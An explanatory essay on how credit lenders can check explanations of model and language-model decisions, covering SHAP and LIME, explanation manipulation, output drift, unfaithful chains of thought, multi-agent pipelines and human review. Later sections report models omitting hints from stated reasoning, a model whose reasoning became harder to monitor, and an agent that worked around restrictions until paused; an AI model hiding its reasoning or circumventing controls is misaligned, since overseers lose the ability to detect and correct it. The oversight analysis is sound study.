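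A worst-case theorem may not describe ordinary models well, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They then tested whether each explanation method could predict which way to move an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Some methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, did much better on several of the tabular datasets. LIME can therefore rank inputs badly across a population and still be a fair guide to the effect of small changes in one application.

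They suggest fixing this by deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. In one example, the question is whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of such cases with no false alarms, as long as the output never changes faster than the inputs. The number of runs rises steeply with the number of inputs tested together, but a lender that only wants to know the effect of debt needs far fewer runs.

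### Same decisions, different reasons

If two inputs, A and B, always match, a lender could replace the model 10 × A with 10 × B, or with 5 × A + 5 × B, without changing any applicant's score. The explanations of those scores might still change.

| Model | Marginal values (A, B) | Conditional values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × A | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 10 × B | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 5 × A + 5 × B | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

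Suppose A is the applicant's district and B is her ethnicity. When the lender changes models, the marginal version shifts the whole reason for the decision from one to the other. The conditional version stays the same, but it can't show whether the lender scores people by ethnicity or by district.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint from May, claims to prove that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the table, a faithful ranking puts A first for the first model and B first for the second, so it isn't stable. A ranking that treats A and B as equal is stable but incomplete, because it leaves their order undecided. A computer has checked the proof, which is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but not that the assumptions fit a given credit model.

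Real inputs rarely match perfectly, but similar effects appear in real data. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on diabetes data. The models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ markedly for a patient who got the same prediction from both. Counterfactuals have the same problem. The researchers also used German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model for a typical person worked on another model that had made the same decision.

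*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares only models whose predictions agree, and attributes much of the disagreement between their explanations to the type of model. It also proposes a score for how consistent an explanation is across such models.

If debt was the main reason for the applicant's score under model 4.2, that remains true after the lender retrains, even if the new model relies more on another input. But the explanation can mislead if it is read as a fact about borrowers. A board told that debt is "the main driver of default" may have learned only which of several correlated inputs the training program happened to use.

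### When methods disagree

Analysts can also get different explanations by applying different methods to the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

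The researchers used these complaints to define measures of agreement between explanations. Suppose one method lists an applicant's top three reasons, in order, as debt, income and missed payments, while another lists debt, time at address and income. Feature agreement is 2/3 because two of the three reasons appear on both lists. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only debt has the same position on both.

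They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 inputs, than on a dataset about criminal defendants, which has seven. Disagreement was at least as great for neural networks as for a simple statistical model. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, though, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both divided the picture into the same regions.

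In a second study, researchers and data scientists saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study was small and used pairs chosen to show varying levels of agreement. The result is still worrying for a lender, because an analyst who picks her favourite method is also choosing which reasons the applicant is given.

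Some disagreement between LIME and SHAP is to be expected, because they measure different things. Of the 25 people interviewed, 24 said that numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. An analyst who knows what she wants to measure can often discard one of the results.

*GRANITE* (2026) offers a way to reduce disagreements that arise when one explanation method accounts for correlations or interactions between inputs and another does not. It splits the data into regions where the explanations agree more closely. For bicycle rentals, it split the data by hour and temperature, and disagreement fell as the regions became smaller. A lender could use separate regions for, say, young applicants and homeowners, but it would then have more explanations to maintain, and the reasons it gave an applicant might depend on which side of a boundary she was on.

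### Explanations from the party that made the decision

Bordt and colleagues consider explanations given by a party with an interest in their content, rather than by an analyst trying to find the best one. A lender that has refused an applicant would prefer to give reasons she can't contest. It can choose the explanation method, the settings, the model itself and the people it compares her with, and it can defend each choice as reasonable.

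On the scorecard, changing only the comparison group could change whether income or debt appeared as the applicant's main problem. Bordt and colleagues built an artificial example in which changing the comparison group moved almost the whole explanation from one input to another. They also found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in the German Credit dataset, and a lender could choose among them without lying.

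Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest lender could hide discrimination from these two explanation methods. Both test a model with artificial applications, many of which look unlike anything a real person would submit. The researchers built a system that applies a discriminatory rule to real applications and a harmless one to those it identifies as artificial.

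They tried this on data about criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. For the loan applicants, the hidden rule depended only on sex. In nearly all test cases, LIME ranked the harmless input as the most important. SHAP was harder to fool but still ranked the harmless input first in most cases, though the sensitive trait sometimes appeared lower in its ranking. The version of the system disguised from SHAP also sometimes made different decisions from the original.

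Later work has not removed the weakness, although *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, still counts manipulation among the field's most significant findings. It also cites a proof that a firm can hide unfairness even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. None of this shows how many firms have tried to do so.

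The attack leaves the discrimination against real applicants in place, so an auditor who compared approvals for men and women would find it. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that an examiner can check whether an explanation fits the model only if she can query the model, and that if she can query it, she should test it directly and ignore the explanation. They leave open how much such testing can establish, and accept that explanations are useful where everyone involved has the same aim, such as when developers look for faults.

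This argument is strong for a regulator that suspects discrimination, but weaker for a declined applicant. She cannot query the model, and a test across thousands of people would not tell her that her credit report lists a debt she has already repaid. Inside the lender, the team that built the model may want the board to approve it, so the validator should generate her own explanations and run her own tests.

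### Readable models or tested ones

The lender could avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models in the first place, because trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly argues that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and that most developers never try to build an equally accurate readable model.

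This argument is easiest to accept if readable models are nearly as accurate as complex ones. The difference can be small for data in tables, such as credit files. In the diabetes experiment by Bordt and colleagues, a linear model did about as well as a random forest.

The September 2026 preprint on heart disease, which compared readable models with large pre-trained models for tabular data, adds a reason to distrust impressive results. Its title attributes the accuracy reported in earlier studies to target leakage, not to the type of model. Leakage occurs when an input reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. A credit model would have this problem if its training data included the number of reminder letters sent after a borrower had stopped paying.

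Both results come from medicine, and neither shows how large the gap would be for a particular lender. A lender that compares the two kinds of model on its own past applications should first remove any data leakage and make a serious attempt to build a good readable model.

Rudin's case for readable models also depends on how people use them. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. A readable model can also contain a proxy that readers miss. The expression 10 × A is easy to read, but a reader will see a district and no mention of ethnicity. Readability also did not prevent Robodebt, whose averaging rule was simple enough to check by hand.

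In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that demonstrated reliability can justify using a tool that nobody can explain. Medicine has often worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin because it relieved pain, long before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, a plausible theory of why something works is a poor substitute for evidence that it works.

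His argument depends on having that evidence, which is harder to get in lending than in medicine. A drug trial follows both the patients who receive the drug and those who don't. The lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so it knows least about applicants above its cut-off, such as the one who scored 14%. It could learn more by lending to a random sample of them, but if the model is right, each loan to an applicant who scored 14% would lose an average of 4,400 × 0.14 − 600 × 0.86 = 100. Even then, good average results would not show that the decision on a particular applicant was correct or that the model did not rely on proxies for protected traits.

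Zerilli and colleagues object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people demand more of machines than of each other. The loan officer of 1985, for example, faced lighter demands than a model does now. This objection is stronger against a demand for every detail of a model's calculations than against a demand for reasons that can be checked, because the loan officer's manager could at least question her.

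Test results may justify using a complex model, but the law in both the EU and the United States still entitles the declined applicant to reasons. If the lender uses such a model and tells her that debt was the main reason, it should at least lower the debt in her stored application, run model 4.2 again and confirm that her score falls.

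## Decisions made by language models and agents

Rerunning model 4.2 is a reliable test because the model always returns the same score for the same data. The language model that handles referred applications, however, may produce the opposite recommendation when it is run again on the same bank statements.

Suppose the system recommends declining an applicant who scored 9%. Nobody at the lender wrote a rule that leads to this result, and several parts of the system could have contributed to it.

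| Part | Who controls it | How a change could alter the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers the model learned in training | The supplier | An update makes overdrafts count for more |
| Prompt | The credit department | "Note irregular income" becomes "note any sign of risk" |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever maintains the policy files and the search software | The search returns last year's lending policy |
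| Tools and settings | The IT department | A length limit cuts off the oldest statements |

Language models and agents have no decision table to check for gaps and overlaps, and US bank guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so a US lender has to devise its own tests. The lender can test the whole system as one unit by giving it cases and measuring the outputs.

### The same application twice

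A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each word. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word, so the same input should give the same output. In practice it often doesn't, mainly because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs on the same input at temperature zero.

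Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual filings, with 16 runs under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, the two smallest models produced identical text every time, while the largest had a consistency of 12.5%. With so few runs, the true figure for the largest could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. The researchers conclude that the small models suit all regulated tasks and class the largest as non-compliant. Five models are too few to show that size is the cause, and the researchers work for IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. Identical text is also an odd standard for a lender, because a model can pass while missing the same overdraft on every run and fail for changing "about" to "roughly" in a summary.

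Recommendations may vary much less than wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had the same model choose one of three outcomes for consumer complaints. When he submitted identical texts again later, 97.2% of the choices matched. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different, but the lender should count changed recommendations separately from changed wording. The summary stored in the decision record is especially important because the lender may never be able to generate the same one again.

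### Changing what should not matter

Repeating a run is only one of the tests the lender needs. It could put together a fixed set of past referred applications and use it in four ways:

| Test | What the lender changes | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Same recommendation |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the applicant's covering letter | Same recommendation |
| Irrelevant detail | One fact that the law or policy says should not count, such as a name | Same recommendation |
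| Relevant fact | Something that should count, such as a missed payment | A different recommendation in cases where the fact is decisive |

Without the relevant-fact test, a model that recommended declining everyone would look perfect.

In Priest's study, two language models rewrote 1,000 complaints to the CFPB in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social class. The models were told to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

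| System | Two versions get different decisions about money | Complaints on which the 36 versions disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev, which returns a probability for each outcome | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The first column of percentages looks reassuring partly because few complaints were awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of versions. If 3.8% of pairs disagree, the first version gets money and the second doesn't in half of those, or 1.9% of all pairs. A version that received money therefore had about a 22% chance (1.9 / 8.6) of being denied it when written in another style.

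The systems did respond to facts. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when an edit added a documented bank error than when one made the problem the writer's own fault. No average difference between groups of writers exceeded half a percentage point. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed most of the instability, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

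Some rewrites altered a fact. Two other language models, acting as auditors, flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. When Priest excluded the flagged versions, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate was still 94% of its previous level. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style didn't help much. It removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and class, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions detectably more stable.

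Names can affect models' answers more in some tasks than in others. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, changed only the name on a deposit and asked which deposits might come from abroad. Across seven models, deposits from English names were labeled foreign in 15.7% of cases, and deposits from other names much more often. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, found no difference in approvals across 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people.

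That model still contained information about race, and when Tripathy and Buckmann artificially strengthened it, they could reverse nearly all the decisions in some groups. Ordinary applicants can't do this, but the researchers also produced bias by changing prompts and by slightly retraining the model. A test that finds no bias by name therefore applies only to the version and prompt the lender tested. The lender also needs to test the questions in its own prompt, since a model may treat names alike when approving loans but differently when classifying deposits.

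The number of cases tested also matters. If changing the name alters no recommendations in 200 pairs, the true rate of altered recommendations could still be about 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. For a lender with 10,000 referred applicants a year, that would be 150 people.

### When the supplier changes the model

*Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed nine suppliers of language models. All nine offer identifiers for particular versions, but only five document one that a customer can keep using unchanged. Only two publish a central list showing which version each general product name currently refers to. A lender that calls a model by its general name can therefore get a different model without changing its own system.

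Using a fixed model version removes some of this risk. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behaviour changed between June and August under an identifier that the supplier describes as fixed. One measure halved, while a related one did not change. Faults on the supplier's servers can have a similar effect. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the AI developer Anthropic describes how three bugs reduced the quality of its models' answers in August 2025. The first bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%, according to InfoQ (2025).

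Erpenbach warned that the system may go unreviewed after such a change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending an agent after each new release until it passes validation again. This only works when the lender knows about the release, so the lender also has to run its fixed test cases on a schedule to catch the others.

Suppose a lender runs 200 cases through a language model every week, and about six recommendations normally differ from the baseline. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 11 changes, so a week with 18 needs investigating. The approval rate would not change if nine of those went from approve to decline and nine went the other way. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research on such "negative flips", in which a new version does worse on particular cases even though it does better on average. It also warns that detecting drift is not the same as governing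 it. Someone at the lender needs the authority to return to an earlier version, or to send applications to officers without a recommendation until the problem is fixed.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A loan officer who sees a language model's recommendation to decline an application may ask the model why. It will generate a clear answer, perhaps that the applicant's income is irregular. The income may be irregular, and that may be a good reason for caution, even if it had no effect on the recommendation.

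Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, a text known as a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out conditions for treating it as a faithful account of how the model reached its answer:

- Causal relevance: changing a stated step, for example to its opposite, should affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer should result from the stated steps, not from something else that they merely rationalise.
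- Completeness: the text should disclose all the critical causes, though not every calculation.

They also ask for soundness, meaning correct reasoning by the standards of the field, but accept that a faithful account can report a mistake.

The lender can test the officer's answer by editing the bank statements so that the applicant's income is regular, then running the model ten times. If the model still recommends declining him every time, irregular income was not necessary for the result, but it could have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient. To check this, the analyst should remove his overdrafts, first alone and then along with the irregular income.

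As Barez and colleagues describe it, Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* added hints to questions, such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the hinted answer and gave reasons for it, even though they would often have chosen differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Accounts of the study differ. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a range of 1–20%, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the figure below 20%. The figures may cover different models or types of hint. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The study is strong evidence that models can omit a decisive influence from their stated reasons, but none of these percentages is a general error rate for such reasons.

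A language model's explanation of its answer can be wrong even when nobody has planted a hint. Researchers analysed the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found a mixture of approximate lookup and addition. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, the method children learn at school.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 models with public weights in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on size. A lender can't tell from that range how faithful its own model is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that models trained to reason are more faithful than others but far from perfect. Many researchers also don't test for faithfulness. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and 217 relied on the text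 as a true account of the model's reasoning.

Developers also check models' chains of thought for misconduct, which works only if signs of it appear in the text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

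The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. Astra did better than Sol in other respects, receiving about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These tests show that a model's conduct can improve while its stated reasoning becomes less informative, though they don't measure whether a model gives accurate reasons for a loan recommendation. A lender that moves to a better-behaved model shouldn't assume that the model's explanations are better too.

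OpenAI also tries to avoid training its models strongly on the content of their chains of thought, because monitoring depends on that text staying informative. The lender could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if it adjusted its prompt until officers liked the reasons. The reasons might become more convincing without becoming more faithful.

A model's stated reasons are still useful as pointers to evidence. If the model's output lists three overdrafts in April, the officer can open the April statement and count them. If she then declines the application because of the overdrafts, the overdrafts are her reason for the decision, regardless of what produced the model's recommendation.

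### Reasons written for applicants

The lender might also use a language model to turn the default model's Shapley values into a letter. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one such explanation of a credit risk score. The language model had the correct values in its prompt and wrote fluently, but it reversed the direction of three of the four factors the researchers could check and left out the size of the loan, which mattered most. One case can't show how often this happens. The lender could guard against these errors with ordinary software that compares every factor in the letter, and its direction, with the original list.

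An explanation can give a correct reason for a refusal and still mislead the applicant by leaving out another. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family refused public housing under US rules. Its assets are over the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal, but the language model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

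Arunkumar tested 141,750 explanations from 20 models in seven rule systems. In 92–99% of denials with several reasons, the five most advanced models named facts whose change could reverse the decision. The weakest model overall did so in 23%. Most reasoning models fell below 80% when a denial had four or more independent reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were true did almost nothing to identify the bad explanations, but asking a strong model whether acting on an explanation would reverse the denial worked much better. The lender has a simpler solution for its eligibility rules, because the rules engine can list every rule an applicant failed.

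### Decisions split among agents

Suppose the lender replaces its summariser with four agents. The first, from an outside supplier, sorts an applicant's transactions into categories. The second adds up the applicant's debt payments, the third compares the total with lending policy, and the fourth coordinates the work and writes a recommendation.

The applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 990 towards debts, which is 33% of his income and below the policy limit of 35%. He also sends his sister 150 a month. The sorting agent labels this as a loan repayment, so his debt payments appear to be 1,140, or 38%, and the system recommends declining him.

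The stated reason for the recommendation, that his debt payments exceed 35% of his income, follows correctly from the figures. The calculation and the policy check were both right. But the outcome depended on how an agent had labelled a bank transfer, and that agent's supplier may not know that the lender has a 35% limit.

Solozobov identifies three problems in systems like this. Decision diffusion means that the outcome emerges from many steps, with no single point of decision. Evidence fragmentation means that records are scattered, which helped put agents last in his comparison of record coverage. Responsibility ambiguity means that it is unclear who answers for the result. In the example, every team except the outside supplier can show that its agent did what it was supposed to do, and the supplier may answer that the label was a reasonable guess.

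Adding more agents doesn't necessarily improve checking. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites a study of 3,600 medical cases in which groups of agents suppressed correct minority opinions in 24–38% of cases. The groups also lost important evidence when they combined their findings.

To trace the mistake, the lender needs the same case number in every agent's log and a copy of everything the agents pass to one another. An analyst could then correct the label, rerun the later steps and see the figure fall from 38% to 33%. This would establish the cause without asking any agent for its reasons. The lender also needs one named owner for the whole recommendation, including the part it buys from an outside supplier.

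### The model proposes and fixed rules authorise

Another option is to let the model propose an action but use fixed rules to determine whether it may happen. For example, the software could block any loan above 10,000 that lacks an officer's signature, regardless of the model's confidence. Seck distinguishes systems in which people can override an output from those in which an action can't happen until a person has approved it. His design has four levels of review. At two levels the case goes ahead, with spot checks at one of them. At the other two it stops and waits for a person.

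Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to authorise medical treatment. It got 10 right, while two ordinary agent designs got six and five. Seck puts more weight on silent errors, which are wrong decisions that the system doesn't flag for human review. His design made none, while the other two made five and six.

Eleven cases are very few, and Seck's summary reports 10 out of 11 correct but describes two wrong answers from his system. The comparison of silent errors is also less impressive than it looks. The five and six silent errors counted for the other designs are all the mistakes they made, so the comparison mostly shows what happens when a design sends no cases to a reviewer. A system that stopped every case would also have no silent errors, so to judge the benefit, a lender would need to know how many correct decisions Seck's system held up.

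Fixed rules firmly limit what a model can do. They are easy to test, and an officer can explain them. But they do not check the evidence they receive. If the 35% rule receives an incorrect figure of 38%, it works as written and the applicant still gets the wrong recommendation. In Seck's design too, a language model summarises the evidence the system retrieves.

The lender can extend its rules to the evidence. Ordinary software can add up the payments, and each figure can link to the transactions behind it. Another rule could send the application to an officer if changing one label would bring it within the limit, as it would here. These checks take time, so the model saves less work as the lender checks more evidence.

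The lender should also check which actions need authorisation. Requiring it only for approvals protects the lender from bad loans but doesn't protect applicants whom the model wrongly recommends declining, because the model in effect makes those refusals alone.

### Supervising conduct when reasons are unreliable

Fixed rules are harder to write for an agent that works for days and chooses its own steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company handled such a model during limited internal use. The model was persistent and sometimes worked around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. The tests OpenAI ran beforehand had missed this, partly because each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

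OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. In the July report, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

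This is OpenAI's account of its own safeguards. It gives no detection rates, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in the replays. The account is therefore better evidence for the method of supervision than for how well the monitor works. OpenAI could restrict the model without first having a reliable explanation of its behavior, because it had a record of the model's actions and the power to stop it.

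A model's stated reasons can still be good evidence of a problem. In one incident, the model's comments and reasoning openly described getting round a control. But the absence of such statements is weak evidence that all is well, particularly given what OpenAI later found about Astra.

At the lender, a monitor could check which files the agents opened, what they changed and whether they contacted anyone. If an agent working on one application opened other applicants' files, the lender could stop it without waiting for an explanation. But the agent that labelled a gift to a sister as a loan repayment stayed within its permissions, so the monitor would not catch its mistake.

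## When staff review of a machine's recommendation is real

A loan officer could catch the agent's mistake about the gift by opening the applicant's bank statement and asking him who received the money. She could also read that his debt payments exceed 35% of his income, click "decline" and move on to the next case. She would sign the decision record in both cases, so her signature doesn't show whether she checked the agent's recommendation.

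### More than a signature

Staff review is meaningful when the reviewer can reach a different decision from the machine and has what she needs to do so for good reasons. That takes five conditions:

| Condition | What it means for a loan officer | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the recommendation | She can open the bank statements and phone the applicant | She sees only the score and the summary |
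| Time | She has long enough to read what she opens | The daily quota leaves a few minutes per case |
| Competence | She can read the statements and knows what the model leaves out | She cannot name a type of case the model handles badly |
| Authority | Her decision stands, whichever way it goes | Approving against the recommendation needs a manager, declining does not |
| No penalty | Her pay and appraisal do not depend on agreeing | Managers rank officers by how often they depart from the machine |

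The lender settles some of the conditions for real review long before an officer opens a case. Suppose it refers 10,000 applications a year to one officer, who has 1,500 hours to review them, or nine minutes each. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, the work needs 3,333 hours, or more than two officers. One officer cannot review every application carefully, even if the procedure manual requires it.

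Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress the human decision-maker's discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers must be competent and authorised to disagree, must understand how the algorithm works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. They don't mention time or penalties. An officer with nine minutes to review a case and a target for agreeing with the algorithm could meet all of these requirements except weighing all the relevant information.

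### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output and check it less than they should. It produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the officer overlooks a problem, such as a missing month of statements, because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation even though the evidence in front of her contradicts it.

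Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency, a related failure to monitor automation closely, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An officer who also answers the phones is in that position. Green, drawing on their review, reports that experts are also susceptible to automation bias, and that it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. A line in the manual telling officers to check the summary is therefore a weak control.

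People also make the opposite mistake of overriding the machine too often. Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The judges were independent and the police could reject a match, but neither condition was enough to make the review good.

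Green thinks the task of review is itself part of the problem, since evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to control its quality.

This is convincing for the lender's default model. An officer who sees an estimate of 9% cannot tell from the file whether it should be 7%. It is less convincing for the label on the bank transfer, because she can check that by asking the applicant. Review is most likely to work when the reviewer can compare the output with evidence the machine lacked or did not use properly. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

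Green also objects to how oversight policies serve the organisations that adopt them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is never allowed to change one has no use. The court had serious doubts about the tool's accuracy, and he thinks it should have dealt with them directly instead of leaving them to each judge.

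Blame can then fall on the reviewer. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting the algorithm.

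### Seventy-five overrides and fifteen more errors

Managers often judge reviewers by how frequently they disagree with the machine. Suppose the lender's officers review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. They overturn 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

| Recommendation | Officers agree | Officers overturn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
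| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The lender would have made 100 wrong decisions without review, but it makes 115 with review because officers miss 70 of the original errors and introduce 45 new ones. The override rate is 75 / 1,000, or 7.5%, which would look like active oversight in a report to the board.

These officers are not guessing. They overturn 30% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the correct ones, so a wrong recommendation is six times as likely to be overturned. But correct recommendations are nine times as common, and six is not enough. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when

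(share of wrong ones overturned) / (share of correct ones overturned) > (1 − *e*) / *e*

At an error rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 9. If the supplier improves the model and the error rate falls to 2%, the right-hand side rises to 49, and officers who are as good as before do more harm relative to the machine alone.

Some errors cost the lender more than others, so counting them is not enough. In the lender's original calculation, a default costs 4,400 and a repaid loan earns 600. If the 30 mistakes that officers caught were all loans that would have defaulted, they saved 132,000. If the 45 they introduced were all refusals of people who would have repaid, they cost 27,000. The lender gains 105,000 overall despite the extra errors, although 45 people were refused loans they should have had. If instead the officers caught 30 mistaken refusals and approved 45 loans that defaulted, they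 saved 18,000 and lost 198,000. The lender therefore needs to know how often its officers make each kind of error.

A target for overrides would make matters worse. According to Green, European and British data protection guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. A lender that responds by urging officers to disagree more will get more overrides, but it has no reason to expect officers to override the recommendations that are wrong. A low override rate is equally hard to interpret, since it could mean that officers never check the recommendations or that the recommendations are nearly always right.

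### When people improve on the machine

The same pattern appears in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

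People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. On tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a loan officer does, that shortfall was 0.27. The results depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

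Two tasks from one research team, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, had the same set-up and the same AI accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who couldn't recognise a fake review had no good basis for judging when the AI was wrong about one.

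These are averages over very different experiments, and many of the participants were students or paid online workers, not staff who do the job every day. The AI systems also date from before mid-2023. The lender therefore cannot infer that its own review lowers performance by 0.27 standard deviations. It can conclude that even where a person does better with AI than without it, the AI alone may do better still.

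In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. Still, dividing the work this way suits the lender. Its software can add up debt payments more reliably than an officer can, but only the officer can phone the applicant and learn that the 150 a month is a gift. She adds information the software lacks if she spends her time on that call instead of forming a second opinion about the 9%.

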